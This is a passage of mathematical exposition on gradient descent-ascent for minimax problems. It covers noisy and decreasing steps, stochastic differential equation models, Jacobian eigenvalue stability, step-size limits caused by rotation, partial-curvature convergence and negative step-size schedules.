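Lu contrasts this with the coupled quadratic for a = c = 1 and b = 2. With η = 0.1, the three algorithms in Lu's comparison all move towards the origin along similar curves, close to the flow. The flow pulls strongly inwards there, so corrections of order η² hardly matter. The flow of xy pulls neither inwards nor outwards, so the corrections determine which way the iterates move. *A unified high-resolution ODE framework for first-order methods* (2026) derives corrected differential equations for a wide range of algorithms. These equations recover the difference between the algorithms by keeping terms in η.

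### Noisy gradients and decreasing steps

For a large dataset, computing the exact gradients at every step costs too much, so training estimates them from a small random batch of examples. The update becomes

z_(k+1) = z_k − η_k(F(z_k) + u_k),

where u_k is the estimation error and the step size η_k may change from step to step. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied iterations of this form in 1951, and the field that grew out of their work is called stochastic approximation. Its main tool for long-run questions is a comparison with the differential equation, which owes much of its modern form to the mathematicians Michel Benaïm, Morris Hirsch and Vivek Borkar. A standard version has four conditions:

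- F is Lipschitz.
- The estimates are unbiased, so u_k has mean zero given everything that has happened before, and its variance stays below some fixed number.
- The steps η_k tend to zero in such a way that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.
- The iterates stay bounded with probability 1.

The step sizes must have an infinite sum because that sum is the total time for which GDA follows the flow. If it were finite, GDA could stop partway along the trajectory. The squared step sizes must have a finite sum to control the noise. The noise in step k moves the iterate by η_k·u_k, whose variance is proportional to η_k², so a finite sum makes the total variance of the noise after step k go to zero as k grows. The choice η_k = 1/k meets both requirements, while η_k = 1/√k fails the second because its squares have an infinite sum.

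Boundedness is often the hardest condition to verify. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) proves it for minimax problems in which f and F are both Lipschitz and the flow never points outward far from the origin.

Joining the iterates by straight lines, with z_k placed at the elapsed time η_1 + … + η_k, gives a continuous curve. Suppose the flow starts from the curve's position at time t, and the two are compared over the next T units of time. With probability 1, the largest gap between them in this window tends to zero as t increases, for any fixed T. A curve with this property is called an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the flow. The window is finite, as in Euler's bound, but the comparison can restart arbitrarily late because the steps and the remaining noise keep shrinking.

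The second part states that, with probability 1, the set of points that the iterates approach again and again is internally chain transitive. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, which uses the concept to analyse stochastic GDA, requires that the flow map the set onto itself and that any point of the set can be reached from any other by following the flow and making finitely many small jumps. This must be possible however small the jumps have to be and however long the flow must run between them. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* states both parts for bounded noise, and *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2010) credits the second to 1996 papers by Benaïm and Hirsch.

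Critical points and closed orbits are internally chain transitive. A path from one critical point to another, together with its endpoints, usually is not, because tiny jumps cannot carry a point back against the flow. The theorem therefore restricts where noisy GDA can end up, but does not guarantee a critical point. Hsieh and colleagues add two results. If the flow has an attractor, and the algorithm starts near it with small enough steps, the iterates converge to the attractor with a probability as close to 1 as desired. A stable critical point is one kind of attractor, but other attractors contain no critical points. If the noise is bounded and pushes in every direction, the iterates have probability zero of converging to an unstable critical point or an unstable orbit. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because an algorithm that starts exactly on an unstable critical point, with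 no noise there, never leaves.

These results also hold for the extragradient method, the proximal point method and alternating GDA. Hsieh and colleagues treat each method's difference from GDA as a bias of order η_k in the gradient. Over the whole run, this bias moves the iterates by at most about the sum of η_k², which is finite by assumption. Decreasing steps therefore remove most of the long-run differences between the algorithms, and an attractor that traps one of them can trap the rest.

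The theorem does not determine the limiting behaviour on xy, because every disc around the origin is internally chain transitive, but the behaviour can be calculated directly. Without noise, each GDA step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + η_k², and the product of these factors is finite exactly when the sum of η_k² is finite. With η_k = 1/k, GDA starting at distance 1 approaches a circle of radius 1.92 and keeps going round it. The extragradient method multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η_k² + η_k⁴, and with the same steps it approaches a circle of radius 0.74. Hsieh and colleagues describe GDA on this function as settling on a circle and the extragradient method as reaching the origin. No single sequence of decreasing steps produces both results, because GDA settles on a circle only if the sum of η_k² is finite, while the extragradient method reaches the origin only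 if that sum is infinite.

### Constant steps and stochastic differential equations

Decreasing steps make progress very slow. With η_k = 1/k, covering 10 units of time takes 12,367 steps. Covering 20 units, enough for three turns around the origin when the objective is xy, takes about 272 million. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, note that constant steps are much more common in practice because they are easier to tune and reach the neighbourhood of a solution sooner.

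A constant η violates the condition on the squared step sizes, so the theorem no longer applies. Over a fixed time T, the flow is still the limit as η goes to zero, because T/η steps, each adding noise with variance proportional to η², give a total variance proportional to ηT. At any fixed η, however, the noise persists, and the iterates keep fluctuating near a stable critical point. The flow does not describe their long-run distribution, because its paths converge to that point.

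A stochastic differential equation keeps the noise. Monzio Compagnoni, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *SDEs for Minimax Optimization*, model stochastic GDA by

dZ = −F(Z) dt + √(ηΣ(Z)) dW.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, and W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time h has variance h in each coordinate. Over one step, which lasts a time η, the random term has covariance η · ηΣ = η²Σ, the same as the noise in one GDA step.

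The approximation applies to averages rather than individual runs. For any smooth function g that grows no faster than a polynomial, the expected values of g(z_k) and g(Z(kη)) differ by at most Cη at every step up to a fixed time T. The proof requires Lipschitz gradients and bounds on the growth of derivatives of f up to the seventh order. In simulations by Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, paths of the equation closely matched averages over five runs of the algorithm. An extragradient method whose trial step is of order η has the same stochastic equation as GDA, so adding noise is not enough to distinguish the two algorithms. A longer trial step, of order √η, leads to a different equation.

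Lotidis and colleagues solve the two standard examples with noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. For f = x²/2 − y²/2, the solution settles into a Gaussian distribution around the origin, with a mean squared distance of ησ². For f = xy, the mean squared distance grows by 2ησ² per unit of time, and there is no long-run distribution. If the path starts farther from the origin than a given distance, the expected time until it first comes within that distance is infinite.

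Lotidis and colleagues then prove corresponding results for the algorithm itself with a constant step size η. If the eigenvalues of S, the symmetric part of the Jacobian, are everywhere above a fixed positive number, then, under mild conditions on the noise, the distribution of the iterates converges to a unique limit. The long-run share of steps spent farther than r from the solution is at most r₀²/r², where r₀ is proportional to √η. If S = 0 everywhere, as for xy, the expected squared distance from the solution goes to infinity, although individual runs need not diverge. They leave games between these two cases to future work.

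With η = 0.1 and noise of total variance 1, the stochastic equation approximates GDA well on x²/2 − y²/2 but poorly on xy. On x²/2 − y²/2, the calculated long-run mean squared distance from the origin is 0.050 for the equation and 0.053 for GDA. On xy, starting at distance 1, the mean squared distance at T = 10 is 2 for the equation and 4.41 for GDA. The equation includes the spreading due to noise but omits the outward drift due to finite steps, which is of the same order in η. This discrepancy is consistent with the theorem of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues, because its error term Cη is also of that order. Even the flow without noise satisfies a bound of the same form, with a different C.

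## Eigenvalues of the Jacobian and the stability of the flow

Near most critical points, the eigenvalues of J determine whether the flow contracts. Let z\* be a critical point and u = z − z\* the displacement from it. Because F(z\*) = 0, the first-order Taylor expansion is

F(z\* + u) = Ju + r(u),

where J is the Jacobian at z\* and the remainder r(u) shrinks faster than |u| as u goes to zero. Dropping the remainder leaves the linearised flow du/dt = −Ju.

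If Jv = λv, then e^(−λt)v solves du/dt = −Ju. Because of the minus sign, solutions decay when the real part of λ is positive and grow when it is negative. The imaginary part gives rotation. Textbooks usually write the equation as du/dt = Mu, so their stability conditions have the opposite sign.

If the eigenvectors of J span the whole space, every solution is a sum of such terms. Otherwise, the terms can also include powers of t. For f = x² + xy, J has the double eigenvalue 1 but only one line of eigenvectors, and the path from (1, 0) is e^(−t)(1 − t, t). The factor t slows the decay, but the distance to the origin still eventually falls faster than e^(−0.99t).

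The test for the full flow, remainder included, has three outcomes:

- If all eigenvalues of J have positive real part, z\* is exponentially stable. For any positive ρ below the smallest real part, there are constants C and δ such that |u(t)| ≤ Ce^(−ρt)|u(0)| whenever |u(0)| ≤ δ.
- If at least one eigenvalue has negative real part, z\* is unstable. Some paths start as close to z\* as desired and still leave a fixed neighbourhood of it.
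- If the smallest real part is exactly zero, the test is inconclusive.

Teschl (2012) proves the first two statements in *Ordinary Differential Equations and Dynamical Systems*, along with a stronger result, the Hartman–Grobman (or linearisation) theorem. The theorem applies to hyperbolic critical points, where no eigenvalue has real part zero. Near such a point, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse maps the paths of the linearised flow to those of the full flow and preserves their timing. If some eigenvalues have positive real part and others negative, the point is a saddle in the differential-equations sense. The nearby starting points from which the flow converges to the saddle form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of eigenvalues with positive real part. Paths starting at any other nearby point eventually move away.

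Teschl also proves that a continuous change of coordinates can turn one hyperbolic linear flow into another whenever the two have the same number of decaying and growing directions. A flow that moves straight into the origin is therefore equivalent to one that spirals in quickly. The change of coordinates preserves the division into decay and growth but not the rates, which the eigenvalues determine.

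### One variable per player

With one variable per player, there is no need to compute the eigenvalues. They add up to the trace T of J, the sum of its diagonal entries, and their product is the determinant D. The possible cases are:

- If D < 0, the eigenvalues are real with opposite signs, so the critical point is a saddle and unstable.
- If D > 0, the eigenvalues are either real with the same sign or a complex pair α ± iβ with sum 2α. In both cases their real parts have the sign of T, so the point is exponentially stable if T > 0 and unstable if T < 0.
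- If D > 0 and T = 0, they are purely imaginary and the linearised flow circles.
- If D = 0, one eigenvalue is zero. The point is unstable if T < 0, and otherwise the test is inconclusive.

Paths rotate when T² < 4D, because the eigenvalues are then complex.

For the coupled quadratic, J has rows (a, b) and (−b, c), so its trace is T = a + c and its determinant is D = ac + b². In the second-order equation, T is the friction and D is the spring stiffness. The origin is exponentially stable exactly when T and D are both positive.

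| a, b, c | T | D | Eigenvalues of J | Flow near the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | straight in |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 ± i | spirals in |
| 1, 10, 1 | 2 | 101 | 1 ± 10i | spirals in, rotating fast |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 ± 0.87i | spirals in |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | ±i | circles |
| 2, 0, −2 | 0 | −4 | 2 and −2 | saddle |
| 2, 2, −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 ± 1.32i | spirals in |

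In the first three rows, the distance from the origin falls as e^(−t), whatever the coupling. With b = 10, the path makes about 1.6 turns per unit of time, and each turn reduces the distance by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 535 for b = 1. The rotation doesn't slow the flow's convergence, but it does restrict the step size of GDA.

The last row is the earlier example of a stable origin that is not a local Nash point. *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (2018) gives another example.

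Larger problems require more conditions. With three variables in total, Teschl's criterion also uses M, the sum of the products of pairs of eigenvalues, and the conditions for J become T > 0, D > 0 and TM > D. Such formulas are of no practical use for a neural network, where a bound that holds in any dimension is more helpful.

### A bound from the players' own curvature

The bound uses the split J = S + A, where S contains each player's own curvature and A contains the coupling. Let Jv = λv, where v may be complex, and let v̄ᵀ be the transpose of its complex conjugate. Multiplying the equation by v̄ᵀ gives

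v̄ᵀSv + v̄ᵀAv = λ|v|².

Because S is real and symmetric, the first term is a real number. Because A is real and antisymmetric, the second is purely imaginary. Writing v = p + iq with real p and q, and taking real parts, we get

Re(λ)|v|² = v̄ᵀSv = pᵀSp + qᵀSq.

The right side is at least μ|v|², where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of S. Every eigenvalue of J therefore has real part at least μ.

Here μ is the smallest curvature that either player has in any direction. At a strict local Nash point, μ is positive, so the point is exponentially stable for the flow, however strong the coupling.

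In this case the stability of the full flow also has a short proof. Close enough to z\*, the remainder satisfies |r(u)| ≤ ε|u| for any chosen ε > 0, so

½ d|u|²/dt = −uᵀSu − uᵀr(u) ≤ −(μ − ε)|u|².

If ε is smaller than μ, the distance shrinks at every moment, at a rate of at least μ − ε. For a general J whose eigenvalues all have positive real part, the distance need not shrink at every moment, but the same argument works if we replace |u| with a suitably weighted distance.

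At a non-strict local Nash point, μ is zero, so the bound only rules out eigenvalues with negative real parts. The linear terms then cannot make the point unstable, but determining whether they make it stable requires further analysis.

The trace gives an upper bound on the smallest real part of J's eigenvalues, which is the rate at which the slowest solutions decay. The diagonal of A is zero, so the real parts add up to the trace of S. The smallest real part therefore lies between the smallest eigenvalue of S and the average of S's eigenvalues.

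### Curvature in only some directions

For f = (a/2)x² + bxy, with a positive and b nonzero, the second player has no curvature and μ = 0. But T = a and D = b² are both positive, so the origin is exponentially stable. The coupling keeps moving the point away from the line x = 0, where the first player's curvature has no effect.

The eigenvalues are (a ± √(a² − 4b²))/2. As long as a is at most 2|b|, the slowest rate is a/2, the average of the two curvatures a and 0. Above 2|b|, the system is overdamped and increasing a slows convergence, because the first player's curvature keeps x so close to its best response to y that y moves only slowly towards zero. With b = 1, the rate is 0.1 for a = 0.2, 1 for a = 2 and about 0.1 again for a = 10.

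Wang and Chizat (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, determine when such partial curvature is enough in any number of dimensions. Without curvature, the flow near a local Nash point splits into rotations in separate planes, each pairing one direction of x with one direction of y. They prove that if J is invertible, all its eigenvalues have positive real part exactly when no eigenvector v of A satisfies Sv = 0, so each plane of rotation must contain a direction in which at least one player has curvature.

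The proof follows from the identity for Re(λ). If an eigenvalue λ has real part zero, then v̄ᵀSv = 0. Since S is positive semidefinite at a local Nash point, Sv = 0. Hence Av = Jv = λv, and v is an eigenvector of A with no curvature along it. Conversely, if v is an eigenvector of A and Sv = 0, then Jv = Av, so J has the same purely imaginary eigenvalue.

As an example, take

f = x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + (k/2)(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ)²,

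with curvature k > 0 in a single direction of x, at an angle θ to the x₁-axis. If θ = 0, the second pair of variables has no curvature and circles forever. At any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees, the curvature reaches both pairs and the flow converges.

The flow thus fails to converge only under an exact alignment. Wang and Chizat conclude that if S is not zero and the coupling f_xy is drawn from a continuous probability distribution independently of S, the flow converges with probability 1. This result assumes that J is invertible, which is false for every f_xy if y has more variables than x and no curvature. Some direction of y then affects neither player's gradient, so the flow never moves in that direction and J has a zero eigenvalue. When both players have the same number of variables, a random f_xy avoids this problem. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved a special case in 2017,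 where one player has curvature in every direction, the other has none, and the coupling acts on all of the second player's variables.

### How fast partial curvature works

Wang and Chizat also estimate the decay rate when curvature is weak compared with coupling. They assume that both players have the same number of variables and that the rotation speeds in the planes are nonzero and all different. Let p_j be the first player's curvature along the x-direction of plane j, and q_j the second player's along its y-direction. Upward curvature counts as positive for the player who minimizes, and downward curvature for the player who maximizes. The motion in plane j then decays at a rate of about (p_j + q_j)/2, and the whole flow decays at the rate of the slowest plane. The error in this estimate is of third order in the size of the curvature.

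In the example with the tilted direction, the two planes have rates of about (k/2)cos²θ and (k/2)sin²θ. At 45 degrees, the slower rate is k/4. This is the average of S's four eigenvalues (k, 0, 0 and 0), and so the largest slower rate possible for this trace. At 10 degrees, the slower rate is only about 0.015k.

With many variables, the convergence rate depends on how the curvature is spread across directions. If the planes have random orientations and S has many eigenvalues of similar size, the expected rate is of the same order as the average eigenvalue. In ordinary minimisation, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian sets the rate, so a single flat direction makes it zero. If only r eigenvalues of S are nonzero while the number n of variables per player grows, the expected rate is at least a constant times n^(−1−2/r), and numerical tests suggest that this scaling is tight. If so, doubling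 n would make convergence about eight times slower when S has only one nonzero eigenvalue. The convergence that partial curvature guarantees may therefore be too slow to be useful in a large model.

In the first of their small experiments, Wang and Chizat drew random 2 × 2 couplings and gave one variable of x a weak curvature. GDA with a small step typically converged exponentially, at a rate proportional to that curvature, as the formula predicts.

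In the second, each player chose a probability distribution over the points of a circle, for a randomly generated payoff. The solution puts all its weight on a few points. One method kept those points fixed at their optimal positions and adjusted only the weights. This gives a bilinear game with no curvature, whose flow does not converge. Mirror Prox, which is related to the extragradient method, converges on this game, but its rate per step was proportional to η². Another method also adjusted the positions, which added curvature, and its rate was proportional to η. It was mostly faster per step, even though it was not given the optimal positions at the start. For some payoffs, however, the curvature does not act in one of the planes where the flow rotates, and the advantage disappears.

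Researchers who study partial differential equations call this effect hypocoercivity. Damping acts in only some directions, but the rest of the dynamics carries every disturbance into those directions. In *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, An and Lu (2025) use this theory to prove convergence for quadratic games by constructing a Lyapunov function that combines S and A, rather than by calculating eigenvalues.

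Related results cover games in which each player chooses a probability distribution and is rewarded for spreading it out. Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, prove local exponential convergence when the distributions at the solution satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which requires exponentially thin tails. An and Wang (2026), in *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, drop that assumption and find convergence at a rate that is a power of t. For distributions with polynomial tails, they also prove that some disturbances far out in the tails decay no faster than a power of t, and that the coupling does not remove them. Coupling cannot restore an exponential rate in these games because damping becomes arbitrarily weak far from the centre.

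### The same Jacobian with different flows

When the smallest real part is zero, the terms that linearisation drops can decide the outcome. Consider

f = xy + s(x⁴ − y⁴)/4

for s = 0, 1 and −1. The second derivatives of x⁴ and y⁴ vanish at the origin, so all three functions have the same J there, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and eigenvalues ±i. The flow is

dx/dt = −y − sx³, dy/dt = x − sy³.

Let R = x² + y² be the squared distance from the origin. Its derivative is 2x dx/dt + 2y dy/dt, in which the terms −2xy and 2xy cancel, leaving

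dR/dt = −2s(x⁴ + y⁴).

For s = 0, R stays constant and the flow circles the origin. For s = 1, R falls everywhere except at the origin, so every path converges to the origin. For s = −1, R grows, and every path that starts away from the origin escapes.

The bounds R²/2 ≤ x⁴ + y⁴ ≤ R² determine how fast the flow converges. For s = 1, a path that starts at distance 1 has R between 1/(1 + 2t) and 1/(1 + t), so after 100 units of time it is still between 0.07 and 0.10 from the origin. The origin is stable but not exponentially stable, because a flow can converge exponentially only if its linearisation does. For s = −1, the same bounds show that a path starting at distance 0.1 reaches infinity at some time between 50 and 100.

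*Controlled-Minimax* states a version of the linearisation theorem that overlooks these cases. In the sign convention used here, the theorem calls a critical point marginally stable if no eigenvalue of J has negative real part and every purely imaginary eigenvalue has as many independent eigenvectors as its multiplicity. Marginal stability normally means that nearby paths stay nearby without converging. The condition is correct for linear flows, but all three functions satisfy it and only xy is marginally stable in this sense.

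A little curvature makes the test conclusive again, but possibly only very close to the critical point. Adding (a/2)(x² − y²) with a > 0 to the function with s = −1 changes the eigenvalues to a ± i, so the origin becomes exponentially stable. Now

dR/dt = −2aR + 2(x⁴ + y⁴),

which is negative if 0 < R < a and positive if R > 2a. With a = 0.01, paths that start within a distance of 0.1 converge, and all those that start beyond 0.142 escape. The eigenvalues of J do not determine the size of the region from which the flow converges.

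### Temporary growth

The eigenvalues give the rate at which the distance eventually decays, but the distance may grow first. In the linearised flow, the largest possible initial growth rate is minus the smallest eigenvalue of S. *Unstable modes in projection-based reduced-order models* (2018) gives this formula for general linear systems, and *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) calls this rate the reactivity. Temporary growth is thus possible at a stable critical point whenever S has a negative eigenvalue, meaning that one player has the wrong curvature in some direction.

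Both coupled quadratics below have eigenvalues with real part 0.5, so the distance to the equilibrium eventually decays as e^(−t/2) in both. Each path starts at (0, 1).

| a, b, c | Growth rate at the start | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −1 | 1 | 1.37, at t = 0.59 |
| 11, 11, −10 | 10 | 3.82, at t = 0.39 |

Large temporary growth and fragile stability occur together. In the second example, reducing b from 11 to 10 makes the determinant negative and the origin unstable. *Unstable modes in projection-based reduced-order models* includes a bound that relates the two. If a change of size ε in J can produce an eigenvalue with real part −g, where g > 0, then the original linear flow grows by a factor of at least g/ε from some starting point. Reducing b to 9 is a change of size 2 and produces the eigenvalue −4.9, so the factor is at least 2.45.

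In the full flow, such growth can carry a path out of the region where the linear approximation holds. A point that passes the eigenvalue test may then attract only paths that start very close to it.

Where S is positive semidefinite, as at every local Nash point, the linearised flow has no such growth. With partial curvature, however, decay may start slowly. For f = x²/2 + xy, the curvature has no effect on a path starting at (0, 1) until x moves away from zero, and the path's distance from the origin is about 1 − t³/3 for small t.

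*The hypocoercivity index for the short time behavior of linear time-invariant ODE* (2021) describes this delay with a whole number, the hypocoercivity index. The index is 0 if S is positive definite. Otherwise, it counts how many couplings a disturbance may have to pass through before damping reaches it. For f = x²/2 + xy, the index is 1. For f = x₁²/2 + x₁y₁ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂, it is 3, because a disturbance in y₂ has to pass through x₂ and then y₁ to reach x₁, the only variable with curvature. If y₂ starts at 1 and the other variables at zero, the distance initially falls by about t⁷/252.

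## From the flow back to the algorithm: how small the step must be

A critical point that attracts every nearby path of the flow can still repel GDA if the steps are too long. The eigenvalues of J determine how long the steps can be before this happens.

GDA applies the map z − ηF(z), whose Jacobian is I − ηJ, where I is the identity matrix. If Jv = λv, then

(I − ηJ)v = (1 − ηλ)v,

so the map's Jacobian has the same eigenvectors as J, and each eigenvalue λ becomes 1 − ηλ. In the linearised map, k steps multiply the component along v by (1 − ηλ)^k. The flow would multiply it by e^(−ληk) in the same time, and 1 − ηλ is the start of the Taylor series of e^(−ηλ).

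Let ρ be the largest absolute value of 1 − ηλ over all eigenvalues of J. The test for the full map resembles the one for the flow:

- If ρ < 1, the critical point is exponentially stable for the map.
- If ρ > 1, it is unstable for the map.
- If ρ = 1, the test is inconclusive.

The first statement, as Mescheder and colleagues quote it from a textbook, bounds the error after k steps by a constant times ρ^k. This bound can be slightly too small when J has too few eigenvectors to form a basis. For f = x² + xy and η = 1/2, ρ is 1/2, but k steps take (1, 0) to (1 − k, k)/2^k, which has an extra factor of about k. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) allows for this factor by giving the rate as (ρ + ε)^k for any ε > 0.

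The limit on the step size follows from

|1 − ηλ|² = 1 − 2η Re(λ) + η²|λ|².

The middle term is the contraction that the map shares with the flow, and the last term is the outward push of a finite step. The sum is below 1 exactly when

η < 2 Re(λ)/|λ|².

This condition must hold for every eigenvalue, so the smallest of these bounds is the limit on GDA's step size. Mescheder and colleagues prove the same condition in their own sign convention. A proof in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* omits the factor 2 from the middle term, which halves the limit. The halved limit is stricter than necessary, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

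Dividing the condition |1 − ηλ| < 1 by η gives |λ − 1/η| < 1/η, so geometrically λ must lie inside a disc of radius 1/η centred at 1/η on the real axis. The disc touches the imaginary axis only at zero, and as η shrinks it grows to fill the right half of the complex plane. Any eigenvalue with positive real part is therefore inside the disc once η is small enough. Eigenvalues that are purely imaginary or have negative real part are never inside, and if J has a nonzero eigenvalue of either kind, the point is unstable for GDA at every step size.

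When each player has one variable and the eigenvalues are complex, 2 Re(λ) is the trace T of J and |λ|² is its determinant D. The limit on the step size is therefore T/D, which is the friction of the equivalent spring divided by its stiffness.

### The cost of rotation

In ordinary minimisation the eigenvalues are real, and the limit is 2 divided by the largest one. In a game, strong coupling and weak curvature can both lower the limit. Take the coupled quadratic with a = c = 1 and b = 10, where λ = 1 ± 10i. For this function each GDA step multiplies the distance from the origin by exactly |1 − ηλ|, whose square is

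1 − 2η + 101η².

GDA converges if η is below 2/101, or about 0.0198. At the best step size, 1/101, each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 100/101. The distance then falls by about half a percent per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 463 steps. Without the coupling, both eigenvalues would be 1, and a single step with η = 1 would reach the solution exactly.

A step size just above the limit is hard to recognise as too large. At η = 0.02 the iterates circle the origin about once every 31 steps and seem to follow the spiral well, but their distance from the origin doubles about every 3,500 steps. At η = 0.1, which works for b = 1, the distance grows tenfold in about eight steps.

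Even at the best step size, the outward push cancels half of the contraction, so the 463 steps cover 4.6 units of time, while the flow takes only 2.3 for the same reduction. Smaller steps lose less of the contraction, but each covers less time, so at η = 0.001 the reduction takes 2,423 steps.

Weakening the curvature makes matters much worse. For b = 10:

| a = c | Limit on η | Best η | Steps for a tenfold reduction |
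|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 | 463 |
| 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | about 46,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | about 4.6 million |

Dividing the curvature by ten makes the flow ten times slower, but it makes GDA about a hundred times slower because the step size must also be ten times smaller. For a single pair of complex eigenvalues, the best step size multiplies the error by |Im(λ)|/|λ| at each step. If the imaginary part is q times the real part and q is large, reducing the error tenfold takes about 4.6(1 + q²) steps.

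*Differentiable Games* (Zhang, 2021), a University of Toronto course lecture, uses the same quadratic and compares GDA with gradient descent using the condition number κ = L/μ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of F and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of S. The number of steps needed is proportional to κ² for GDA and to κ for gradient descent on a single function. In the example, κ = √101, and GDA takes 463 steps for a tenfold reduction, while gradient descent on a quadratic with curvatures from 1 to √101 takes about 12.

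Simultaneous updates cause much of this slowness. Zhang reports that alternating GDA also needs only about κ steps. In the example with η = 0.18, both eigenvalues of the alternating map have absolute value 0.82, so in the long run its iterates also get ten times closer to the equilibrium about every 12 steps.

Computing all the eigenvalues of J is rarely practical, but the previous section's bound gives a safe step size without them. At a strict local Nash point, Re(λ) is at least μ and |λ| is at most L, so GDA converges locally for any η below 2μ/L². In large problems this bound can be far below the true limit, because the direction with curvature μ may hardly affect the rotation.

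A single fast rotation restricts the step for all variables. Suppose the game above has a second, independent pair of variables with curvature 0.01 for each player and no coupling. On its own, this pair would reach its solution in one step with η = 100. When the fast pair is present, η must stay below 2/101, and the slow pair then takes more than 11,600 steps for a tenfold reduction. Gidel and colleagues prove that the best step size for the whole system lies between half the limit and the limit.

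### No constant step works for xy

For f = xy the eigenvalues are ±i, so no positive step size η gives convergence, consistent with the divergence found earlier. In a bilinear game xᵀBy, the squared distance from the origin in each pair of singular coordinates grows by a factor of 1 + η²σᵢ² per step, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value of B, so the most strongly coupled pair diverges fastest.

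On xy, varying the step size between iterations does not make GDA converge, even if the two players use different step sizes, as long as none is negative. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, consider a step α for x and β for y. Each update is a linear map that multiplies areas by 1 + αβ, which is at least 1 if neither step is negative. The updates therefore cannot take every starting point to the origin, because that would require shrinking areas to zero.

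Negative steps escape this argument. In the schedule that Shugart and Altschuler propose for bilinear and quadratic problems, x takes a normal step of size h while y steps backwards by the same size, and in the next update they exchange roles. On xy the two updates give

(x, y) → (x − hy, y − hx) → ((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y).

Any h between 0 and √2 makes this a contraction, and h = 1 reaches the solution in two updates. The movements of order h cancel, leaving a movement of order h² straight towards the origin. The same schedule can fail when the gradients are nonlinear, so for general convex-concave problems the paper analyses a different, randomised schedule. These methods use the same gradients as GDA, but they do not apply the map z − ηF(z) or follow its flow.

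### Exponential stability carries over

The disc argument implies that if the flow converges exponentially to a critical point, GDA does too for all small enough η. All eigenvalues of J then have positive real part, so each sets a positive upper limit on η. Since J has finitely many eigenvalues, the smallest of these limits is also positive.

Farzin, Pun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability Connection Between Discrete-Time Algorithms and Their Resolution ODEs*, state a more general theorem. It applies when an algorithm and a differential equation share an equilibrium and are both given by continuously differentiable functions. One step of the algorithm with step size η must differ from the equation's solution after time η by at most a constant times η^r, where r is at least 2. If the equilibrium is exponentially stable for the equation, it is also exponentially stable for the algorithm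 at every step size up to some positive η\*.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function V that decreases along the flow at a rate of at least c|u|², where u is the displacement from the equilibrium and c > 0. One step of the algorithm should then lower V by about ηc|u|², apart from an error of order η². For a small η to guarantee a decrease arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, this error must also shrink at least as fast as |u|². The condition printed in the paper does not ensure this, but GDA satisfies it. Since F vanishes at the equilibrium, |F| is at most L|u| nearby, so one GDA step differs from the flow by at most a constant times η²|u|, which changes V by at most a constant times η²|u|².

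For GDA the theorem adds little to the eigenvalue condition, which also gives the value of η\*. The theorem is more useful for other algorithms. Farzin and colleagues apply it to the extragradient and proximal point methods, for which the plain flow is too crude an approximation, and to variants of Newton's method.

### Slower convergence does not

The word "exponentially" cannot be dropped. Consider again

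f = xy + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4,

whose flow converges to the origin from every starting point, though only at a rate of about 1/√t. The eigenvalues of J at the origin are ±i, so those of the map are 1 ± iη. Their absolute value exceeds 1, and the origin is unstable for GDA at every step size.

The squared distance R = x² + y² shows where the iterates go instead. One GDA step changes it to

R_next = R − 2η(x⁴ + y⁴) + η²|F|².

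Near the origin |F|² is close to R. The inward pull is thus of fourth order in the distance and the outward push of second order, so the push wins close enough to the origin, however small η is. Further out the pull wins. Over a full turn at nearly constant distance, x⁴ + y⁴ averages ¾R², and the two effects balance when

2η · ¾R² = η²R, or R = 2η/3.

Iterates that start near but not at the origin therefore settle close to a circle of radius √(2η/3). This radius is about 0.26 for η = 0.1, 0.082 for η = 0.01 and 0.026 for η = 0.001, so getting ten times closer to the solution requires a step size a hundred times smaller.

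The example contradicts another theorem in the paper by Farzin and colleagues. According to that theorem as printed, if a compact (closed and bounded) set attracts the flow, exponentially or not, it also attracts the algorithm for all small enough steps. A single point is a compact set, so the theorem would imply that the origin is stable for GDA here. The proof wrongly assumes that a small η makes an error of order η² smaller than the flow's inward pull. The pull vanishes as the iterates approach the set, but the error term in the proof need not.

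Some of the paper's applications of this theorem are nevertheless correct. One is to f = x² − y⁴, where x and y are not coupled. GDA updates y to y − 4ηy³, which moves any small nonzero y closer to zero, so no general theorem is needed.

Farzin and colleagues describe earlier work with a weaker result. Under that work's assumptions, the discretised system converges to a neighbourhood of the attracting set, and the neighbourhood shrinks to the set as the step size goes to zero. The circle of radius √(2η/3) shrinks in the same way. *Lyapunov stability of the Euler method* (2025) calls the Kloeden–Lorenz theorem a powerful result on the asymptotic stability of Euler's method, but says there seem to be no results on mere stability, where paths stay near a point but need not converge to it.

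### Random starts and unstable points

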